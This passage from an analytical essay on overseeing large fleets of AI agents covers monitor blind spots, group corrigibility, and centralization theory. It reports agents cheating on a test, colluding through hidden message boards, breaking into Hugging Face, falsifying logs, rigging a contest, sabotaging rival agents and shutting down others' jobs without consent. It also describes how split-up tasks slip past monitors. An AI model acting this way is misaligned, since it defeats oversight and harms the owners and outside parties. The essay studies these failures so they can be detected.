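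Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. This is another reason to build the monitor on a different model from the agents. Anderson argues that the monitor's model should ideally come from a different family too, which is a less common practice.

A model's judgment is even worse when it reviews its own work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either right after taking them or in a new conversation. In one test, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when the code appeared as its own earlier work. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A company that can use only one model should run each check in a new conversation, although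 the new copy will still have the same blind spots.

Choosing a monitor from a different company may not be enough to get different blind spots. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight model reduced the correlation to 0.07. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that a panel similarly improved when some of its most accurate judges, which largely duplicated one another, were replaced with less accurate ones.

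But a weaker monitor makes more errors of its own. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the leading models were right about 92% of the time and the weaker ones about 66%. Suppose monitors had these accuracy rates on both good and bad actions. Requiring approval from two leading models would let through 4.8% of bad actions and 89% of good ones. Replacing one of them with a weaker model would let through 3.6% of bad actions but only 62% of good ones. The weaker model is too unreliable to have a veto over routine work, but the company could use it to decide which approved actions deserve a closer look.

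Even an equally accurate second monitor costs money to run, and its maker may need access to the company's code and logs. It also adds false alarms. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 14,500 alarms a day, almost all of them false, and a second one with independent errors would nearly double that number. If the second monitor checked only irreversible actions, and these were 1% of all actions, it would add fewer than 150 false alarms a day.

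A company can find out how much a second monitor adds by testing both on the same planted violations. If each misses 10% of 1,000 violations, about 10 will get past both monitors when their misses are independent, and about 53 when half of each monitor's misses have a common cause and the rest are independent.

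## Which failures can be seen only across the whole fleet?

Sometimes every agent's actions look acceptable, or only slightly odd, and the harm appears when somebody compares the records of many agents. A second monitor adds little here if both monitors read one agent's log at a time. Such failures are the best argument for a central overseer, because an engineer who watches 50 of the invented company's 10,000 agents doesn't see the rest.

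### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a fleet may not be corrigible even if every agent in it is corrigible on its own. A company that only tests agents individually could therefore miss this failure.

They start from an older model with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, ask first, or switch itself off. Only the person knows what the action is really worth, so asking protects against harmful actions. But the person makes mistakes and may refuse a good action, so a confident agent would rather not ask. If the agent's estimate of the action's value has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent prefers to ask when

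|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent asks when its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts without asking when the estimate is higher, and switches itself off when it is lower.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent in a group individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, asking is at least as good for it as its other options. They call the group corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, "everyone asks" must be a stable outcome, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every stable outcome, asking must be at least as good for each agent as its other options.

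In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60%, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48. Agent 1 then expects these results:

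| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each agent is individually corrigible because it prefers to ask if the other scraps its campaign. But if agent 2 launches or asks, agent 1 does better by launching. With agent 1 launching, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too, and the manager never gets to decide. The agents avoid asking because it would give the manager a chance to run only the other agent's campaign, and each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had asked.

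These agents are barely corrigible, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. More generally, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if their actions together are worth exactly the sum of what they are worth separately. Even a small interaction between the actions can break this guarantee. Suppose an agent values its action at 0.4, but the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both happen. If the other agent acts, this agent's action is worth 0.55 to it, which is above the limit, so it stops asking.

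The model covers only two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and can override the off switch. Real agents may not weigh expected values this way. We therefore can't use the result to estimate how often fleets will resist correction, but it does show that it isn't enough for each agent to pass tests on its own. In the invented company, tests of single agents are informative for separate products, because changes to them hardly interact. Changes to the shared login library do interact, so headquarters should test the agents that work on it as a group. This would be unusual, since Anderson points out that the safety tests AI companies publish almost never cover groups.

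### A harmful task in harmless parts

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agents, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only the main decisions.

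The attackers' software divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, so an overseer of one agent would have seen a routine request. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses. The attack's sustained activity was visible at a higher level and eventually triggered detection. Anthropic needed another ten days to map the attack's full extent, and it could see only what the attackers did with its own models.

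Linking the tasks matters because many weak signs of an attack can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of task. One such task raises the odds that the user is an attacker to only two in a million. Twenty of them from the same user, if each counts as independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, so the user is about as likely to be an attacker as not. An overseer who can't tell that the tasks belong together sees 20 unremarkable requests. In practice, the evidence would build up more slowly, because an honest security tester also makes many such requests in a row.

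The same thing can happen without an attacker. One of the invented company's agents might copy customer records for a test, another might back up the test data, and a third might move old backups to an outside storage service. Each agent follows its instructions, but together they send customer records outside the company.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to cheat on an OpenAI test of how well they could hack. Each agent had its own task in its own isolated environment, and the agents weren't supposed to have any contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, before the break-in, they left messages for one another in a software store they all used and got onto the internet.

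Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Much of this was visible in individual logs. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part for that reason. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI already knew what to look for. Even so, the incident is weaker evidence for a central overseer than it first seems, because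 a monitor on each agent would probably have detected the attack.

With the records of many agents, a reviewer can also explain what the group was doing. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run an experiment for the others, which in a single log looks like an agent breaking its own equipment for no reason.

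Only a comparison across agents could show why so many of them turned to the message board. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An overseer who had noticed this could have stopped the agents and also removed the unsolved tasks.

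It is less clear how much the group changed its members. Anderson suspects that agents rarely found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

### Matching prices and a flooded queue

The sellers in Anthropic's market experiment colluded whether or not they had a private channel. With the channel, one seller warned the others in the first round against a price war, so an overseer could have spotted the collusion by reading a single agent's messages.

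Without the channel, there were no messages to read, and honest shops often match their competitors' listed prices too. An overseer would need every seller's prices and the wholesale cost to notice that these sellers weren't competing. They all paid the same wholesale price, and competing sellers with equal costs should undercut each other until prices are close to cost. Even then, the overseer couldn't easily distinguish collusion from a habit shared by copies of one model, though customers would overpay in both cases.

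The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue sent about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. A reasonable rate depends on the queue's capacity and on how many other agents use it, which an overseer of one agent doesn't know. Suppose the invented company's test machines can handle 100 requests a second. If all 10,000 agents use them, each can send one request every 100 seconds, but if only 100 agents do, each can send one every second. Local overseers can enforce such a limit once someone who sees the whole queue has set it.

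### What a fleet-wide overseer has to record

An overseer can't connect agents' actions without knowing which agent did what. Many of OpenAI's agents used the same login for the software store, which makes it hard to tell from the store's records which agent wrote a message. Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. They also had to reconstruct when each action happened, because the logs they received gave only approximate start and end times for each agent's run. A company can avoid much of this work by giving every agent its own identity, recording who launched it, and timestamping every action.

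A company also shouldn't rely on logs that its agents can edit. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs. The tests were all small, and the false entries were meant to fool the automated grader rather than people. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records.

Records of messages have to cover more than the official channels, because agents may communicate through any place where one can write and another can read. Anderson describes a similar case that the UK's AI Security Institute found in August 2026, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

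Resource use is the easiest to record because nobody has to interpret any text. On July 4, a week before the break-in, OpenAI's agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working. The outage led responders to discover that agents had taken control of the store. A count of requests per agent might have revealed the problem earlier. Similarly, an unusual number of reversed changes could reveal that two agents have conflicting instructions.

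### What the central view costs

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyze the logs, or roughly $300 per log. At that price, one review of the invented company's 10,000 agents would cost about $3 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, since the investigators went over the same records many times. But comparing agents with one another adds work. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so an overseer can't compare them all and has to choose which to compare, such as those that use the same files. More comparisons also produce more false alarms.

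No person could read that much, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents wrote over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading, and in one case played down plainly deceptive behavior. A central overseer with all the records may therefore still get a misleading account of them.

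A complete log also creates a privacy risk, because it puts customer records, employees' instructions and passwords in one place. The company could leave the contents with each team and send headquarters only a record of who wrote where, when and how much. At OpenAI, that record would have been enough to reveal heavy traffic between agents that were supposed to be isolated, but not what they were planning.

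A central log is also an attractive target, because anyone who breaks into it can read everything or erase the evidence. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board before then, but couldn't rule it out. Keeping a second copy under separate control would reduce this risk, but that copy would need protecting too.

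Totals can also be falsely reassuring. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply. If agents send 1,000 unauthorized messages every week and the serious ones increase from 5 to 100, the total doesn't change. Headquarters has to count serious cases separately, and deciding which are serious often takes local knowledge.

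### Could local overseers share reports instead?

An organization might avoid many of these drawbacks by letting local overseers exchange reports. Suppose four overseers each see five of the 20 suspicious tasks in the example. Each calculates odds of 32 in a million, which is far too low to escalate, so nobody sees the pattern if they report only suspicious cases. But if each sends its result and the user's identity, anyone can combine the four results and reach the same conclusion as a central overseer. A few numbers from each team would also be enough to detect matching prices or a flooded queue.

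This works when the overseers know in advance what to share. It works less well for a problem nobody expected, as happened at OpenAI before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents using the software store as a message board, but on-call staff decided the test didn't have to stop. After the July outage, responders repaired the store, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed on July 7. Those leading the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Agents built a new board the next day and broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI didn't discover the break-in until about a week later.

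OpenAI's staff therefore had several of the important facts weeks in advance, much like Anthropic's voting groups, whose members each held facts that the group failed to use. A central log alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the responders in June had already found the message board and misjudged it. OpenAI also lacked clear rules about who should connect such sightings and who could stop a test. It is now centralizing incident response, defining which behavior staff must escalate, and specifying who can pause or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

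Reports also leave out details that may matter later. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which helped establish that the companies were investigating the same incident. They couldn't have made that match from a report that agents had "obtained some outside credentials". Local overseers can still make most of the judgments, but headquarters needs access to the original records as well as the reports. It can leave most of those records unread until an alarm, an outage or a call from another company gives it something to search for.

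## Does coordination among agents require a central authority?

When two teams' decisions have to fit together, headquarters can make both decisions, or the teams can talk to each other and each make its own. The historian Alfred Chandler thought coordination in large firms depended on a hierarchy of managers. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, gave his divisions wide powers and set up committees where they could exchange ideas. Economic theory partly supports both men, and experiments with AI agents suggest that a clear rule can often replace a manager.

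### Exaggerating to headquarters and to each other

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a firm with two divisions. Each wants a decision that suits its own conditions, but both also gain if their decisions are similar. The profit of division 1 is

−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, θ₁ is the decision that would suit division 1's conditions best, and δ is the importance of coordination. The first term is the loss from a decision that doesn't suit the division, and the second is the loss from decisions that don't match. Division 2's profit has the same form.

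Suppose two teams at the invented company each decide how long their product keeps a customer logged in. Eight hours is typical, but 11 would suit team 1's customers best. Customers who use both products dislike it when the times differ.

Each division's manager gives a weight of λ to his own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, so λ measures his bias. At λ = 0.5 he cares about both equally, at 0.75 he cares three times as much about his own, and at 1 he ignores the other division.

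The firm first decides who will hold the decision rights. Each manager then learns what would suit his own division and sends one message, which nobody can check. In a centralized firm, the messages go to headquarters, which makes both decisions to maximize total profit. In a decentralized firm, the managers send them to each other and then decide at the same time.

Managers exaggerate to headquarters because it compromises between teams more than each manager would like. If headquarters believed that team 1 needed 11 hours and expected team 2 to need 8, it would give team 1 10 hours when δ, the weight on coordination, is 0.5 and about 9.6 hours when δ is 5. The more coordination matters, the less each team's own conditions affect the decision, and the more its manager wants to exaggerate them.

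Between managers, by contrast, the incentive to exaggerate weakens as coordination matters more. Team 1's manager wants team 2's manager to move closer to his choice than she does. If he overstates his needs, she expects a longer login time from him and lengthens her own. But when coordination matters a lot, she already has good reason to follow him, so he gains less from exaggerating.

Alonso and colleagues calculate how far a manager would like the listener to overestimate his division's needs, as a fraction of their true distance from the typical case. When he reports to headquarters, the fraction is

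(2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ),

and when he reports to the other manager, it is

(2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ).

When λ is 0.75 and δ is 0.5, these fractions are 0.20 and 0.91. Team 1 needs three extra hours, but its manager would like headquarters to believe it needs 3.6 and team 2's manager to believe it needs 5.7. When δ is 5, the fractions are 0.43 and 0.55, and team 1's manager would like them to believe it needs 4.3 and 4.7 hours, respectively.

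As in Dessein's model of advice, listeners expect exaggeration, so only vague reports are credible. The more senders want to exaggerate, the vaguer their reports are and the more uncertain listeners remain.

| Managers with λ = 0.75 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration to headquarters | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Exaggeration to the other manager | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty left after a report to headquarters | 5% | 9% |
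| Uncertainty left after a report to the other manager | 14% | 11% |
| Average loss if headquarters decides | 0.368 | 0.524 |
| Average loss if the managers decide | 0.371 | 0.529 |

The losses are multiples of the combined variance of the two divisions' needs.

### When headquarters should decide

Each manager reveals more to headquarters than he would to the other manager, because headquarters' aims are closer to his own. But headquarters has to rely on messages about both divisions, while each manager knows his own division's conditions exactly. If the managers' bias, λ, is below 17/28 (about 0.61), the firm should delegate however much coordination matters. If the importance of coordination, δ, is below about 0.19, it should delegate however biased the managers are. Above both thresholds, headquarters should make the decisions if the managers are biased enough for the given δ. At λ =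 0.75, it should do so whenever δ is above about 0.39.

Whether to centralize often makes little difference. In the table, centralizing reduces losses by less than 1%. If each manager cares only about his own division and δ is 1, centralizing reduces them by 8%, from 0.50 to 0.46.

Bias therefore matters at least as much as the need for coordination. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profit, and some acted against the company's interests. Sloan's committees gave the divisions a place to talk, but he thought a new bonus plan, which also rewarded managers for the whole company's profit, was almost as important. The oil company BP took similar steps in the 1990s, when it divided its exploration business into almost 50 units. It set up groups where unit heads could share ideas, and it began to consider their help to other units in promotions. These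 cases fit the theory, but Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of it.

If λ is exactly 0.5, the two arrangements perform equally well. Firms can't easily reach that value, because managers who earn as much from another division's success as from their own have less reason to work hard for their own division. AI agents don't need that incentive, and if a company's instructions can remove their bias, it matters much less who decides.

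The timing of decisions also matters. If one manager decides first, he suits himself and leaves the other to adapt. Headquarters then does better at any level of bias, if coordination is important enough. Agents in a shared repository are closer to this version of the model, because the others must work around whichever change enters first.

The model covers work decisions, such as how to design a product. Nobody in it misbehaves or has to be stopped, so it applies to oversight only by analogy. The analogy is closest when overseers' decisions have to fit together. For example, two engineers may each decide how strictly to review their agents' changes to the shared login library. Strict review by one does little good if the other lets everything through. By the model's logic, the engineers can settle this between themselves if neither cares much more about their own deadline than about the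 other's product.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

The four settings in *Worse Together* come close to the biased case, because each agent in a team worked only for its own user and the users shared something scarce. Paliskara and colleagues found that a single coordinating agent that served every user did better than the team in all four settings.

In the first setting, four to 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight, but their shared computing budget was too small to run every job. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, teams whose agents could message each other reached 30%, and teams without messaging reached 7%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

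In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents took some action during the run, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. By contrast, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a company that judged its agents only by the group's total output would encourage them to take resources from each other.

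In the second setting, four users each wanted a software fix included in a release, but the test machines couldn't process every fix before the deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. In the fourth, a group made a shared food order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as paying more than an equal share.

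| Setting, with Claude Opus 5 | Team with messages | Coordinator | Most successful change to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% of best value | 64% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Software release | 81% of best value | 92% | A stated order of priority, which raised the score to 97% with a lead |
| Clinic | 70.5% of patients | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions, which raised the score to 95.3% |
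| Group orders | About half the coordinator's rate | | Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages |

The coordinator had authority, but it also read every user's request in one place, like the single agent in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment. The comparison alone therefore can't show whether the teams lacked a decision-maker, the facts or a shared idea of what mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues also changed the teams in ways that help separate these explanations.

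### Which changes helped the teams

For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change the jobs, and in another it could only give advice. Both versions beat the leaderless teams at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, both versions also beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of 16. The advisory lead could not make decisions, so it probably helped by ranking the jobs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it had some real authority but no formal authority.

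The software release gives clearer evidence that knowing the priorities can matter more than having a lead. Without instructions about priorities, the team's agents merged the more valuable of two fixes first in only 19% to 49% of cases, while the coordinator did so in at least 97%. Teams with a lead and the release manager's priorities reached 97% of the best possible value, though in only 15 runs per model. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when they knew the priorities. Sonnet 5 agents did too, but only if they were also told to drop the lowest-ranked fix.

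At the clinic, the new instructions told agents to insist on same-day appointments for urgent patients, use relevant facts they heard from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams then overtook the coordinator, 95.3% to 84.3%, as did the Sonnet 5 teams, 91.8% to 74.2%. This shows that a procedure can help agents more than a central decision-maker does. However, the coordinator apparently didn't get the new instructions, so the results don't show that a team would win if both followed the same rules.

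The Opus 5 teams at the clinic usually failed for reasons other than a lack of information. In 80% of the cases where a patient's facts arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. More communication didn't reliably help either. Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when agents could message each other and 81.0% when they could communicate only through shared records such as patient notes.

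Letting only a lead agent place group orders made almost no difference to the success rate in tests by Paliskara and colleagues. When they reran failed Opus 5 runs, 45.5% succeeded with no changes, 47.4% with a lead, and 73.1% when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The ordering agent had been sent the special request in at least 94% of completed team runs, but the message was in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Appointing a lead doesn't fix this, because a lead with unread messages misses the request too.

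Three of the four settings are now a public benchmark called MAMUBench, which has 74 scenarios. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which means few researchers will be able to afford many repetitions.

### How much depends on the task

Agents that share a goal don't have the bias that Paliskara and colleagues built into their teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organizing such agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget. In centralized teams, a lead agent divided the work and combined the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus.

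| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |
| Average, including a sixth task | 47% | 46% | 48% |

In the table, the two kinds of team never differ by more than about five percentage points, while the effect of using a team at all ranges from a gain of 28 points to a loss of 29. Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can study separately, such as regulation, company filings and operations, whereas making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. Centralized teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although a third agent could have done the whole job.

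Alonso and colleagues' model predicts roughly these similar averages when managers are unbiased. The match may be partly a coincidence, though, because their model assumes that communication uses no resources. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, and decentralized teams used only slightly fewer than centralized ones.

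Central leads did catch some errors. Agents that worked independently left out relevant context 24.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% in decentralized teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. They don't show that independent teams gave four times as many wrong answers, which would be a strong argument for a central lead. By the study's other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

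They also found that teams tend to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two benchmarks they added later, but the statistical link between the threshold and team size weakened under stricter tests. Their formula picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back. It predicted success rates much less reliably on a new kind of task, so a company should still test the alternatives on its own work.

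These experiments used models from the generation of GPT-5 and limited each attempt to about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so every message left less room for thinking. Newer agents can reason for far longer, but teams still don't always justify their cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, alone and in teams with a lead. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the agents working alone, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

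Lattimer and colleagues also found that the best structure depends on the task. They organized the same ten agents either as one group or as several separate teams, and the better choice improved results by up to 13 percentage points. In their experiment with mathematics problems, agents that worked together tended to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which probably explains why the arrangement that began by exploring alternatives did best. It solved about five more problems than an ordinary team of four.

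### Teams without a leader

Leaderless teams do well when their members can recognize a good result. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared directory and no assigned roles. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times its size. Four agents also wrote a very small program that recognizes handwritten digits, beating the best earlier human solution. The program's size and accuracy are easy to measure, so any agent could see whether another's idea was an improvement. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

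*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) reports a similar pattern for teams that learned from experience how to divide their work. They answered 66.7% of mathematics and physics questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member alone and 58.7% for that member given as much computing power as the whole team. Across eight benchmarks, the teams gained most where agents could tell correct from incorrect reasoning. This may also explain why leaderless teams did so badly with the shared computing budget. Each agent could see whether its own user's jobs had finished, but had no guidance on how to compare one user's jobs with another's.

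Anthropic's search for security flaws was also easy to split up, and other agents could check each flaw. A group of 45 agents that coordinated through a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents that searched assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so much of the group's advantage probably came from its freedom to choose where to look.

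Larger teams find it harder to coordinate by conversation. A team of 50 has 1,225 possible pairs, but only 49 links between a lead and everyone else. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps grows faster than the number of agents, and they project about 157 steps for a team of ten, compared with seven for a single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. A shared directory avoids some of this growth because each agent reads one place instead of talking to everyone.

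Large teams are still hard to coordinate with a lead, because the lead has to keep track of everyone's work and can become a bottleneck. The leads in the computing-budget experiment lost their advantage over the coordinator at 16 users. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also found that centralized and decentralized teams have different weaknesses.

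### A chief executive in name

Putting one agent in charge may change very little. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups could form their own teams, some were told which teams to form, and some had a chief executive whose assignments the other agents were told to accept. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that wasn't adjusted for human players.

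The choice of model mattered much more. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

The chief executive ran on the same model as the other agents, so it probably had the same poor taste in games. Its title didn't give it better information or a clearer idea of what makes a game good. The experiment is weaker evidence about coordination, because a well-coordinated group with poor taste would still make a bad game. Anthropic also averaged its measures of coordination over the three sets of instructions, so the averages can't show whether the chief executive helped agents combine their work.

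### Agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic created a conflict that agents couldn't resolve by working harder. It told each of three copies of a model to translate the same Python program into a different language. The agents had four hours and didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model.

Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use.

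Sometimes one agent won the conflict by force, usually by locking the others out, and sometimes all but one gave up. In other runs the agents agreed to a truce, and many of these agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Greater ability also had a downside, because agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before they made peace.

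Agents can reach a truce without a central authority, but the truce doesn't necessarily give the owner what they want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between programming languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. Rust won, and the other agents abandoned their users' instructions, though nobody had authorized the agents to choose the language.

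In Alonso and colleagues' model, managers compromise more as coordination becomes more important. But there is no useful midpoint between two programming languages, so somebody with authority over all three users had to choose one.

### What a rule adds and what an authority adds

A single rule can settle many conflicts. Suppose each of the invented company's 200 teams has one conflict a day with another team, which makes 100 conflicts a day. If headquarters spends half an hour on each, it needs about six full-time people. If a company-wide order of priority settles 90% of them, headquarters needs only five hours a day for the rest.

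The software-release experiment suggests that agents can follow such an order without a lead. But the order came from the release manager, so the agents still relied on a central decision made in advance.

Software may also have to enforce the rule. In the group-order setting, Paliskara and colleagues tried written rules against ordering too early and overriding other people's requests. The rules helped, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator, and agents kept overriding requests. The software block seems to have worked better, probably because an agent couldn't forget or ignore it. In the translation experiment, permissions that kept agents out of each other's accounts would have prevented much of the sabotage.

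Some conflicts still need an authority. A rule could require an agent to stop when it finds another agent changing the same program for a different purpose, but the agents couldn't learn from the rule which purpose the company prefers. An authority can also set priorities when the value of the work changes too quickly for a fixed list. However, the authority will depend on the teams' reports, and biased teams will exaggerate the value of their own work.

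The company could discourage exaggeration by giving each team 100 priority points a week to divide among its jobs. A team that overstates one job then has fewer points for the others. Headquarters wouldn't have to judge each claim, though it would have to decide how many points each team deserves.

An authority is also useful when a rule no longer fits the situation. The clinic's instruction to find a same-day appointment for every urgent patient works as long as there are routine appointments to move. If two urgent patients need the last available appointment, both agents can follow the rule and somebody must still decide which patient gets it.

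## Why do organizations swing between centralization and delegation, and would fleets of agents do the same?

Firms rarely settle permanently on how much authority to delegate. Many centralize, find that decisions have become slow or badly informed, delegate, find that their divisions no longer work well together, and centralize again. In one theory, this cycle is the best a firm can do, even when nothing outside the firm changes. That theory depends on people being slow to change their habits, so it may not apply to AI agents.

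### Hewlett-Packard and ABB

The electronics company Hewlett-Packard is a well-documented example. *Hewlett-Packard Company*, an encyclopedia entry, dates its highly decentralized structure to spring 1974, when each division began running its own research and development. McKinney and Meza (2017) describe the consequences in *The HP Ways*. Three divisions developed computers that were incompatible with one another. John Young, who became chief executive in 1978, had the company's central laboratory design a single replacement, and he took control of budgets that division heads had guarded. The project was expensive and the share price lagged. Unhappy employees went to the chairman and co-founder, David Packard, who made Young simplify the organization.

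Young retired in 1992. His successor, Lew Platt, delegated even strategy to the operating units. The units clashed with one another, and the company missed the rise of the internet. From 1999, a series of chief executives hired from outside ran the company centrally.

It was hard to judge either structure by its results at the time. Much of the revenue from Young's central project arrived after he had left, so Platt's decentralized company did well for several years partly because of a decision made while it was still centralized.

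Verley, HP's head of communications, recalls in *My HP Remembrances* that the company switched between centralization and decentralization many times. Announcements of centralization promised "greater integration and coordination", while those of decentralization promised a "more nimble" company. His staff kept the old announcements and reused the wording because the reasons hardly changed.

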